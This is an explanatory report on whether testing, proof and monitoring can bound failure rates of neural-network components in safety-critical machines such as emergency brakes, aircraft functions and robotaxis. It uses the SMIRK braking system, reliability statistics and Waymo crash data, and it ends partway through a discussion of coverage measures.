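# Can pre-deployment testing bound the behaviour of learning systems in safety-critical machines?

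## What are safety-critical machines, learning systems and certification?

An automatic emergency brake applies a car's brakes when a collision is imminent. It is a safety-critical machine, one whose malfunction can kill or seriously injure people. Flight controls, infusion pumps and surgical robots are others. A November 2026 release from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, describes emergency braking as standard on almost all light vehicles. Some of these brakes rely on a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples. The supplier Mobileye runs one on its EyeQ6L driver-assistance chip, according to its product director in Driving Vision News' *Mobileye Subject Matter Expert* (2025).

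Certification is the formal decision, by a regulator or an authorised body, that there is enough evidence of a machine's safety to allow its use. For a conventional machine, some of that evidence can come from engineers reading the program and comparing it with its requirements. Engineers can check little of a trained network this way, so its certification depends much more on testing.

SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system, is a small example that introduces the main ideas. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published it in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, with its code, data and test results. It runs only in a driving simulator, and they warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. A radar detects an object ahead, and ordinary software calculates the time to collision. If that time is under four seconds, the software sends the latest camera image to a neural network that locates pedestrians.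 A second network then measures how far the image departs from the training images, and a few hand-written rules discard absurd results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes these checks, SMIRK brakes at full power.

### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a mathematical function. SMIRK's pedestrian detector takes in an image of 752 by 480 pixels, which is a long list of numbers, and returns rectangles that mark possible pedestrians, each with a confidence score. Between input and output lie 191 layers. A typical layer computes

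h = σ(Wx + b)

where x is the list of numbers coming in, W is a table of weights that multiply them, b is a list of constants, and σ is a simple fixed function. In SMIRK's inner layers, σ leaves positive numbers alone and shrinks negative ones towards zero. The result h becomes the input of a later layer. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, about 7.5 million of them here. They carry everything specific to the task: with other parameters, the same code could detect bicycles, or nothing at all.

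Training sets the parameters. In supervised learning, as EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, describes it, the developer supplies examples with the correct answers attached. A cost function measures the gap between the network's outputs and those answers, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to narrow it. SMIRK's developers used the common method of stochastic gradient descent, whose basic step is

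θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, or error, on a small batch of examples, ∇L for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η for the size of the step. Each step moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction to reduce the loss. SMIRK's training went through the images ten times in batches of eight. Nobody chose any of the 7.5 million parameter values, but the developers did choose the confidence score above which a detection counts as a pedestrian. They set it at 0.448 to keep false detections below one per thousand images on data held back from training.

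Freezing the network means no longer applying the update step and storing θ as it stands. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, points out that such a model is deterministic, so an identical input always produces an identical response, right or wrong. But a frozen machine can still have a memory. Once SMIRK has rejected an object as unfamiliar, it keeps rejecting that object whatever later images show. The same image can therefore lead to braking on one occasion and not on another, even though no parameter has changed.

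### Frozen systems, version updates and learning in service

Three easily confused arrangements differ in whether and how a system's parameters change after release. A *frozen system* keeps the parameters it had at release. Under *version updates*, the developer trains, tests and installs a new set of parameters, and each machine is a frozen system between installations. With *learning in service*, the machine changes its own parameters using data it receives in use. Two cars that leave the factory identical then develop different parameters, and soon neither has the ones the developer tested.

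Suppose an emergency brake keeps stopping for a shadow under a particular bridge, and the driver keeps overriding it with the accelerator. A brake whose network is frozen will keep making the mistake. A manufacturer that issues version updates might collect recordings from the bridge, retrain the network and check the new version for regressions, meaning failures at things the old version did correctly. A brake that learns in service might treat each override as a correction and stop braking there within a week, but the same adjustment might also make it miss a pedestrian who steps out of the shadow.

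The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls the fixed kind "learned AI" and the changing kind "learning AI". Under the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), developers must assure each updated version of learned AI afresh. For learning AI, they would have to assure the learning process itself, since they cannot qualify every version. The roadmap avoids the usual terms "offline" and "online" learning because readers might take them to refer to an internet connection. A car that sends recordings to its manufacturer every night is still fixed if its own parameters do not change. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, is a method of training, so a product trained this way is also fixed if the training ends before release.

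### How engineers certify conventional safety software

The work begins with identifying hazards. SMIRK's developers identified two in a workshop. The system might fail to brake for a pedestrian, which carries a high risk of death, though the driver can still brake. It might also brake for no reason, which they called ghost braking. This can also be fatal, and the driver can do almost nothing to counteract it.

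Engineers derive requirements from the hazards. SMIRK's top requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The developers refined this into error limits for the detector. Within 50 metres, it may miss pedestrians in at most 7% of images, and within 80 metres, it may produce false detections in at most 0.1% of images. In conventional software, engineers keep refining until each low-level requirement corresponds to a few lines of code, and they can trace every line back to a requirement that justifies it.

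They then write tests from the requirements and measure code coverage, the share of the program's statements and branches that the tests exercise. A rule such as "alert if the time to collision is under four seconds" has two branches, and tests at three and five seconds exercise both. If no test reaches a branch, either a test is missing or the program contains code that no requirement calls for.

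A neural network breaks this chain because, as the FAA explains, the designer cannot derive requirements that describe the individual weights, so tracing ends at the network as a whole. Coverage also becomes much less informative. The code performs much the same multiplications and additions for every image, so a single photograph exercises nearly all of it. The difference between a good detector and a dangerous one lies in the parameter values, which coverage does not measure.

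The established car safety standard, ISO 26262, also fits learning systems poorly because it deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. A neural network that overlooks a child in a dark coat may be running exactly as built. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such cases, in which the intended function is inadequate.

In aviation, the more severe a possible failure, the more rigorous the development must be. The five design assurance levels, A to E, correspond to failures with catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor and no safety effects. Severity also determines the maximum permitted probability of failure. Pai gives a limit of one in a thousand per flight hour for a failure with minor effects. The limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion, which the International Federation of Airworthiness explains by starting from a goal of less than one accident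 per ten million flight hours. The calculation assumes that a large aircraft has about a hundred failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, and divides the risk equally among them. Each is then allowed one occurrence per billion hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

Engineers do not show that software meets that number. According to Pai, aviation's software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities and rely on a rigorous development process to find and remove errors. Only hardware has to meet a numerical target. Pai expects regulators to require both an assurance level and a numerical target for learned components. In Pai's example, a system uses a neural network to spot "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis, and warns the crew. Losing the warning counts as a minor failure, so its probability can be at most one in a thousand per flight hour. An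 analysis of how the parts could fail together allots four in ten thousand per flight to signs that the network misses. Allowing for an average of two signs per flight, Pai halves this to give the network a target of two in ten thousand per sign.

### Testing, proof, monitoring and the safety case

Evidence about such a machine applies only to its operating domain, the stated conditions in which it is approved to work. SMIRK's domain is a single-lane rural road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Real products must work in a much wider range of conditions. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Mobileye Ready to Meet FMVSS 127 with Vision-Only System*, the US rule for emergency brakes requires cars to brake for a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 90 mph and for a pedestrian at up to 45 mph, by day or night. NHTSA found in preliminary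 tests that model year 2025 cars struggled at high speed and in low light, and has proposed moving the rule's main deadline from 2029 to 2031.

*Testing* means running the machine on a finite sample of inputs and checking the results. Testers from a company that had not helped build SMIRK's detector ran it on 208,884 images of simulated figures absent from the training data, including the only child. The detector alone missed pedestrians in 0.18% of images within 50 metres, but its false detection rate was 0.21%, above the permitted 0.1%. With the second network switched on to reject unfamiliar images, false detections fell to 0.015% but misses rose to 3.2%, and both figures met the requirements. The developers also tested the whole braking system in simulated encounters. They chose 25 of the 2,430 possible combinations of speed, distance, angle and appearance so that every pair of values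 was covered. SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23.

*Formal verification* is a mathematical proof that a system satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set. For example, a proof might show that the detector still reports a pedestrian in a given image however the pixels are altered, so long as no pixel changes by more than 1%. Such a proof would cover an astronomical number of images without anyone having to test the detector on them. Formal verification requires a specification, a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. Borg and colleagues did not attempt it because they judged testing to be a much more mature method for networks like theirs.

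*Monitoring in use* can happen on board, where one component checks another as the machine runs, as SMIRK's second network does. Engineers call the checking component a safety filter if it is simpler than the one it checks, separately verified and able to override a command that would take the machine out of a safe region. Monitoring can also happen on the ground, where the manufacturer collects reports from the whole fleet and corrects the faults that emerge, though this cannot protect the first person a fault injures.

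*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. It consists of claims, the evidence for them, and the arguments that link the two. Test results are evidence, but developers must also argue why results on simulated figures in a simulated field should count towards the claim that the brake is safe. The method that SMIRK's developers followed called for 34 separate documents and data sets, even for one pedestrian on an empty road.

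### Three meanings of "bound"

To say that testing or proof "bounds" a machine's behaviour can mean three different things.

A *rate bound* is a limit on how often failures occur. Pai defines the probability that a frozen model fails as

p = Σ 1(x) · Pr(x)

The sum runs over all possible inputs x. The term 1(x) is one if the model responds wrongly to x and zero if it responds correctly, and Pr(x) is the probability of meeting x in use. Freezing the model fixes 1(x), but Pr(x) still depends on the conditions of use, so the same brake has different failure rates at noon and at dusk. Since testers see only a sample of inputs, they can state a limit on p only at some level of confidence. This limit is called a confidence bound.

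The unit of a failure rate also matters, because a low rate per image can hide a much more worrying rate per encounter. SMIRK's 3.2% is a rate per image, and the camera supplies ten images a second, so an isolated miss does little harm. But the misses clustered. SMIRK missed about 2% of images of pedestrians within 80 metres. If those misses had been random, roughly 0.4% of five-image sequences would have contained two or more, but the testers measured 2.3%.

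An *exclusion bound* is a guarantee that a named failure never occurs for any input in a stated set. A proof can provide one, and so can a design restriction. For example, if the electronics cannot apply the emergency brake above 60 km/h, they cannot cause ghost braking (braking when there is no obstacle) at motorway speed, but they also cannot brake to prevent a real collision at that speed. The guarantee does not cover other failures or inputs outside the stated set.

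A *severity bound* is a limit on how bad a failure can be. To set one, engineers assume that the failure will happen and design to limit its consequences. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), a circular on the design of aircraft systems, applies this principle to single failures, which should not prevent "continued safe flight and landing". SMIRK has no such limit on ghost braking, because it always brakes at full power. Capping the force or duration of braking would make false stops less dangerous but no less frequent, and would also weaken genuine stops.

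None of these three senses of "bound" implies another. A machine that fails once in a billion hours may kill everyone aboard when it does, while one that fails daily may do no harm. Aviation's target for catastrophic failures is a rate bound whose strictness depends on the severity of the failure. A design assurance level describes how carefully people developed the software. It doesn't quantify how the software will behave, so it isn't a bound in any of these senses.

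## How much can failure-free testing prove?

The most direct way to get a rate bound is to run the machine for a long time and see nothing go wrong. Suppose that it fails at a constant rate of λ failures per hour, and that failures are independent, so one failure makes the next neither more nor less likely. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is

P(no failure in n hours) = e^(−λn)

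The higher the rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. The 95% confidence bound is the rate at which a clean run of n hours would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting e^(−λn) to 0.05 gives λn = 2.996, so the bound is about

λ = 3/n

A thousand failure-free hours therefore support a bound of three failures per thousand hours at 95% confidence, or 4.6 at 99%. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95% confidence means a machine with a failure rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying below the bound.

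The rule applies even to a frozen network, because the situations it encounters arise unpredictably. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) makes this point about all software.

For a machine that acts only when called upon, n is the number of demands instead of hours. An emergency brake needs both versions of the rule, with encounters for missed pedestrians and hours for ghost braking. SMIRK braked on time in all 25 of its simulated encounters. Its developers did not draw those encounters at random from real use. Even if they had, the result would have shown with 95% confidence only that the brake reacts late or not at all in fewer than 11% of encounters.

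### One failure per billion hours

Aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure is one per billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing that a system meets this limit would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or roughly 340,000 machine-years. Running many copies at once would finish the test sooner, but the total hours would be the same. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the limit is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. At that failure rate, a one in ten chance implies roughly 100 million flight hours, so the test would require about thirty times as much flying as the fleet does in its whole life.

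Machines that meet the limit would often fail the test, too. A machine whose true failure rate is exactly one per billion hours has only a 5% chance of completing 3 billion hours without a failure. To have a 95% chance, it would need to be nearly 60 times better than the limit. If a single failure occurs, the total needed for the same bound rises to 4.7 billion hours, even if the failure was bad luck.

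Developers usually test until something fails, repair it and carry on, rather than waiting for a failure-free run. A reliability-growth model then extrapolates from the lengthening gaps between failures to the failure rate of the latest version. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, applied such a model to six programs from an earlier experiment. In one, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Their target was a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. At ten inputs a second, that allows about three failures per million billion inputs. On the fitted trend, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet that target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs, the last bug would take between 45,000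 and 680,000 years to appear.

The waits are long because testing tends to reveal frequent faults first, leaving the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system whose estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 seconds after 6,380 seconds of testing and repair. After 74,364 seconds, nearly twelve times as long, the estimate had risen to 1,054 seconds, less than four times the earlier figure. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults would each cause an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

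Littlewood thinks a more serious problem for safety systems is that the latest repair may have introduced a new fault. The record from before the repair puts no limit on how much damage that fault can do. The conservative course is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free running since the repair.

### Why redundant versions do not escape the problem

Engineers build very reliable hardware by duplicating less reliable parts. The software equivalent is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the failures are independent, two fail together about three times in a trillion executions. Butler and Finelli calculate that at one execution per second this comes to about one system failure in 100 million hours. Testing each version alone would then be enough, and testing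 can establish a failure rate of one in a million.

Without independence, the same figures for the individual versions are compatible with a system failure probability anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred per hour. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested independence by running 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers make similar mistakes, and, as Littlewood and Strigini note, some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. The same worry applies to separately trained networks, since a pedestrian in dark clothes at dusk is hard for any camera-based detector to spot.

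Testers also cannot establish independence for the machines that need it most. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours but fail together once in 10 million. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, so the testers might conclude that the versions were independent and estimate a failure rate for the system hundreds of times lower than the real one. To rule out this error, they would have to measure the rate of joint failures directly, which is the original problem.

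### What a clean record predicts

A Bayesian analysis answers a more natural question: given a clean record, how long is the machine likely to last? It treats λ as uncertain and starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the assessor believes before the test. Littlewood and Strigini use a convenient family of priors with two adjustable numbers, a and b. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

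R(t) = ((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))^a

When a is 1, b acts as a number of failure-free hours that the assessor credits to the machine in advance. An assessor who knows nothing sets b to zero, and the formula becomes t₀/(t₀ + t). The chance of surviving as long again is then one half. A machine that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 95% chance of lasting another 53 hours and about one chance in a million of lasting another billion.

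The formula also shows how much a strong prior contributes. Suppose an assessor wants an even chance of a million more failure-free hours but can test for only 1,000. If a is 1, b must be 999,000. The assessor must therefore believe, before the test, that there is an even chance of 999,000 failure-free hours. The test raises that figure to a million, so it contributes only 0.1% of the total.

### Can prior evidence shorten the test?

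Zhao and colleagues argue that prior evidence can still help, as long as assessors do not claim to know more than they do. A full prior distribution contains many details that nobody can justify, and when a test produces few or no failures, those details can largely determine the result. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, requires only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below ε". It uses whichever prior consistent with this belief leads to the least favourable conclusion.

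For a failure-free test, the least favourable prior places the confident share of belief exactly at ε and the rest just above p, the highest acceptable rate. If θ is the prior confidence, the running needed for 95% confidence afterwards is

n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ)/(p − ε)

If ε is a hundredth of p, an assessor who starts with 90% confidence needs 0.75/p failure-free hours, a quarter of what the 3/n rule requires. At 50% the saving disappears, and a sceptic who starts at 10% needs 5.2/p, more than the rule requires. At 95% the formula gives zero, because the assessor already believes the conclusion. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), which reviews statistical methods for automated vehicles, favours the conservative approach for claims of high reliability. But the approach does not make it practical to demonstrate aviation's limit of one failure per billion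 hours, since even 90% prior confidence leaves about 750 million hours of testing, or 86,000 machine-years.

To justify the 90%, Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the record of similar systems that passed similar checks and asking what fraction later proved free of safety faults. Littlewood and Strigini show that a short record is weak evidence. If we start from ignorance, the probability that the next project succeeds after n successes in n projects is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so ten successes out of ten still leave an 8% chance that the next one fails. They also doubt that anyone can measure how similar two software projects are.

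A simple component offers firmer ground. Zhao and colleagues expect engineers to be unable to prove a car's learned driving functions correct, but they may be able to verify a monitor whose only job is to bring the car to a safe stop. Littlewood works out the benefit for a nuclear shutdown system, in which a simple hard-wired backup stands behind complex software. If the software's failures are independent of whether the backup contains a fault,

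P(system fails) ≤ P(software fails) × P(backup is imperfect)

If software fails once in 10,000 demands and its backup has a 1% chance of being imperfect, both should fail together at most once per million demands. Tests could support the first figure, and proof might support the second. The calculation assumes that the software's failures are independent of whether the backup has any fault. This is more plausible than the independence assumption Knight and Leveson refuted, because it concerns only whether a fault exists and pessimistically treats a faulty backup as failing whenever the software does. For a learned system, the backup would be a safety filter, and the bound is only as good as the argument that the filter is perfect.

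### When testing is enough

Some requirements are modest enough to test directly. The protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, originally had to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Littlewood calculates that testers need about 46,000 failure-free demands for 99% confidence in that figure. A test of that size took place after the regulator had licensed the system. During licensing, the tests did not represent real demands closely enough, and the experts agreed to claim only one failure in 1,000 demands. A review of the plant's wider safety case showed that this was sufficient.

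Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that computers have made such tests practical for many small programs. Showing with 99% confidence that a program fails less than once per million uses takes 4.61 million successful tests. Ashmore's test system, at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, ran 320 tests a second on each processor core, so a 32-core computer could run them all in under eight minutes. For a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags, the same computer could test all of the roughly 134 million possible inputs in less than four hours, which would remove any uncertainty about untested inputs.

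Neither result extends easily to a pedestrian detector. Even if SMIRK's camera recorded only 256 shades of grey, the number of possible images would have about 869,000 digits. Testers can still sample images, but the sample has to match real use, and they need a way to check each answer. An executable specification did this automatically for Ashmore's program, whereas people usually have to label what is in a street scene. Ashmore also concedes that if the requirement is set per hour instead of per use, the 4.61 million tests become 4.61 million hours of testing. Testers may be able to simulate those hours faster than real time, but then they must also show that the simulator is faithful.

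### How many miles would a car need?

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied the same statistics to self-driving cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

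Showing that the cars are better than human drivers is much harder. If λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ the true rate of the cars, the required mileage is about

n = λ₁((1.645 + 0.842)/(λ₀ − λ₁))²

The first number in the brackets sets the confidence at 95%, and the second gives an 80% chance that the test will detect a real improvement. Because the difference between the rates is squared, halving that difference roughly quadruples the mileage. Cars that cause 20% fewer deaths would need 11 billion miles of testing, or 5 billion if the testers accept an even chance of missing the improvement. Cars that cause 5% fewer deaths would need 215 billion. The comparison depends on counting deaths, and the 11-billion-mile test would involve about 99 of them.

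Kalra and Paddock consider these figures optimistic because the calculations treat the human rate as exactly known, though it changes from year to year and was 1.73 in 1994. They conclude that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before release and will need other evidence. They also conclude that some uncertainty will remain when the cars go on sale.

### What Waymo's record supports

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes the largest record of this kind. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in five US metropolitan areas. At RAND's national rate for human drivers, we would expect about three deaths over that distance (271.3 × 1.09/100 = 2.96). Even a record with no deaths would therefore only just match the human rate at 95% confidence.

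The record does contain at least one death. According to the incident tracker Humanoid Liability, a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco in January 2025, including an empty Waymo waiting at a red light, and one person died. Another fatal crash involving a Waymo, in Dallas, came after the June cut-off. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, reports that Waymo was not to blame. The human death rate includes people killed by other drivers, so a fair comparison must count such crashes on both sides, even though the San Francisco crash was clearly not a failure of the Waymo's software. Counting the San Francisco death alone raises the 95% bound from 1.10 to 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, well above the human rate. Waymo says it has too few miles to test for a difference in fatal crashes.

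Less severe crashes are common enough to give a clear answer. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. Its human benchmarks come from police records in the same areas, adjusted for where its cars drive. The last row instead uses RAND's national death rate.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles for three expected events | Expected in 271.3 million miles | Waymo |
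|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 1,024 | 183 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 437 | 80 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 58 | 3 |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million | 3 | not reported separately |

A system with no events on its record can be shown to beat the human benchmark, at 95% confidence, only after it has driven far enough that human drivers would be expected to have had three. That takes less than a million miles for injuries of any kind and hundreds of times as many for deaths. Waymo has had 3 serious crashes where the benchmark predicts 58, and chance is not a plausible explanation for that difference. The 95% upper bound on Waymo's true average is 7.8 such crashes over the same distance, which is 87% below the benchmark.

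The death rate may soon become testable. If Waymo's cars really cause 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, about 580 million miles would give an 87% chance of showing that they cause fewer. In March 2026, Waymo was driving over 4 million miles a week, and at that pace it would reach that total around the end of 2027. A 20% improvement would take about half a century to demonstrate at the same pace. Inferring fewer deaths from fewer serious injuries is reasonable, but it assumes that the same kinds of crash cause both.

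There are reasons both to trust and to doubt the size of these reductions. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published the method in a peer-reviewed journal (*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, 2025), and other researchers can download the data. Waymo raises the human injury count to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that never reach the police, but that figure is national and may not fit each city. IIHS, a US road safety research institute, notes in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* that Waymo discloses its driverless mileage voluntarily and other companies do not, so nobody can calculate the other companies' crash rates. IIHS also made its own comparison, using about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. It found that Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers overall but a higher rate in Austin,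 according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

The reductions are also averages. Waymo had 15 injury crashes at intersections, against an expected 404 for human drivers, but 88 front-to-rear injury crashes against an expected 169. The comparison leaves out motorways, and none of the cities has much snow. An average can also conceal a specific fault, as Waymo's software recalls show. All these miles were driven after release. Waymo uses its safety case to decide whether a new version is ready, and checks that decision afterwards against the crash record.

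### What the arithmetic assumes

A failure-free record bounds the future failure rate only if the machine in use is the same as the machine that produced the record. Waymo's figures do not strictly meet this condition, because they combine many software releases. They give an average across versions, and the newest version may have very few miles of its own. Splitting the record by version would bound each version's failure rate separately, but much less tightly. Developers could try to carry some of the evidence over to each new version, but they would need grounds for believing that the change had not made the system less safe.

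Learning in service breaks the condition. A thousand identical frozen machines accumulate evidence a thousand times as fast as one, but once each machine learns from its own experience, a failure-free hour on one no longer counts as evidence about the others. If a machine also changes its parameters every week, and assessors treat each change as Littlewood treats a repair, its failure-free record restarts weekly and never exceeds 168 hours. The 3/n rule then gives a bound of about one failure every 56 hours, however many years the machine has worked without failure. This is the most pessimistic reading, since most small changes probably do little harm, but assessors cannot tell from the failure-free hours which changes those are. Butler and Finelli add that if the failure rate varies with time, testers must estimate it at every point, which takes even more testing than estimating a constant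 rate.

The conditions of use must also match those of the test, even for a frozen machine. Littlewood warns that engineers cannot test a program in one environment and then calculate its reliability in another. Learning could help by adapting the machine to roads or patients that the test did not include. But it could also change the conditions. For example, a car that learns to drive closer to the vehicle ahead will meet more emergencies.

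Finally, someone has to recognise each failure, because a missed one counts as a success and makes the bound too optimistic. If the machine learns from its apparent successes, a missed failure can also reinforce the behaviour that caused it.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the failure rate of the whole car may stay roughly constant while its learned component changes, if a fixed safety subsystem catches most of that component's errors. They call this only a first approximation, because each change to the learned component also changes the errors that the subsystem has to catch.

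## Is a machine with fixed behaviour easier to certify?

Freezing a machine's parameters is the simplest way to keep it identical to the one testers examined, and it makes several other parts of an engineer's work easier.

### The case for freezing

A test result applies to the system that was tested. To use it for a car on the road, an engineer has to show that the car runs the same system. If the system is frozen, the engineer can compare its stored parameters with the tested ones, bit by bit, in seconds. If the system has been learning, its parameters will differ from the tested ones, and the engineer has to argue that the differences don't matter. Nobody can judge that by reading the 7.5 million parameters in a network like SMIRK's.

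Faults in a frozen system are also reproducible. An engineer who feeds in the same data from the same starting state gets the same failure, and can then look for the cause, test a repair on the same case, and keep that case as a regression test. Because every unit in the fleet is identical, a fault in one car is present in all of them, and one update can remove it from the whole fleet. In a fleet of a thousand cars that have each learned separately, the same fault might exist in forty, and the manufacturer would have to examine every car to find out which.

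If a car's parameters were fixed at release, investigators can load them after an accident and replay the recorded sensor data. If the car was still learning, its parameters at the moment of the crash may exist only in the wreck, unless it regularly saved copies elsewhere. EASA asks for data recording in its guidance partly for such investigations, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

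There is also a legal reason why fixed behaviour is easier to certify. Aviation rules hold the designer responsible for a system, and the FAA roadmap states that the AI itself cannot be accountable. The roadmap therefore distinguishes learned AI, whose algorithm is under the designer's direct control, from learning AI, which adapts in operation. A designer can more easily answer for a fixed set of parameters than for what a machine learns in use.

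The roadmap gives two ways to assure a system when nobody can qualify its individual versions. Developers can build the assurance into the operating environment or into the learning process. Either approach would have to deal with a machine that gets worse in service because it learns something inaccurate, or something true only of one unusual place. The FAA suggests this may take new regulations, such as rules for active monitoring or recurrent certification. In 2024 it expected learning AI to remain at the earliest stage of research for more than three years. For highly critical learned AI, it thought internationally agreed methods might be possible within three to five years.

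Collins Aerospace has already taken a small frozen network through part of this process. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests altitudes to the pilot, using a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. Bezzecchi and colleagues report (Cofer works at Collins) that the company submitted the network's design, operating domain, training data and test results, and that the FAA agreed on a method for showing compliance. The function is at level D, the lowest design assurance level for a failure that has any safety effect, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice.

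However, identical cars share any blind spot, so the whole fleet can fail in the same snowstorm. Installing two copies of a frozen network in one aircraft gives no protection against a learned error, because both copies will make it. Separately trained networks might do better, but Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, leave open how different their data, architecture and starting values would have to be.

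### What has to stay the same

A network with frozen parameters can still compute slightly different results on different chips, because computers round their results. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds that to 101. Real processors keep far more digits, but a network adds up millions of products, and different chips add them in different orders. An object whose score is almost exactly at SMIRK's threshold of 0.448 could therefore count as a pedestrian on one chip and not on another.

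*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustance Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) reports that in the 2025 edition of a competition for programs that prove properties of neural networks, the same task could give different verdicts on different hardware. Under EASA's guidance, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, a change to the computing platform requires an analysis of which evidence has to be produced again, and an earlier approval does not carry over automatically. Keeping a machine's behaviour fixed therefore requires freezing the chip and the software that runs the parameters, as well as the parameters themselves.

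Repeating a training recipe with the same data and settings usually produces a different network, which the developer has to test separately. Training normally starts from random parameter values and takes the examples in random order, both determined by a number called the seed. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, confirmed an earlier finding that changing one bit of the starting values can make two networks' answers differ as much as a new seed would.

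### How many inputs can a small camera image have?

An object can stay the same for years and still be impossible to test completely. Consider a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, the size used in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It has 784 pixels, each with 256 possible shades, so the number of possible images is

256^784 ≈ 10^1888

Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2^784 images, or about 10^236. The program that Ashmore tested could be checked exhaustively because it had only 134 million inputs. At the same speed, about 10,000 tests a second on 32 processor cores, testing every black-and-white image of 6 by 6 pixels would take 78 days, and testing every image of 7 by 7 pixels would take about 1,700 years.

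Most of these images are speckle that no camera will ever record. Their number doesn't affect the 3/n rule for failure-free testing, which depends on how many tests the machine passes. If testers can sample from real use, they can bound the failure rate of an image classifier as tightly as that of a pocket calculator, but they can't rule out a failure by trying every input.

Conventional programs have enormous input spaces too. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, but this doesn't worry engineers, because they can read the code and see that it treats huge groups of inputs in the same way. They can then test a few inputs from each group and infer how the program handles the rest. Coverage measures are meant to confirm that the tests haven't missed a group.

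### Why coverage measures fail

The strictest coverage measure in common aviation use is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). For the rule "brake if the object is close and the radar is working", the tests must make the rule come out both true and false, and show that each of the two conditions can change the outcome on its own.

Neural networks make code coverage measures either very easy or practically impossible to satisfy. Ordinary code coverage is easy. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) cites an experiment in which one randomly chosen input covered 100% of the code. For MC/DC, the difficulty depends on the function inside each neuron, as *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) explains. Some networks use tanh, a smooth curve that contains no decisions, so full coverage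 is trivial. Others use ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each ReLU neuron therefore contains a decision, and a hundred of them can have up to 2^100 combinations of decisions, which makes full coverage intractable.

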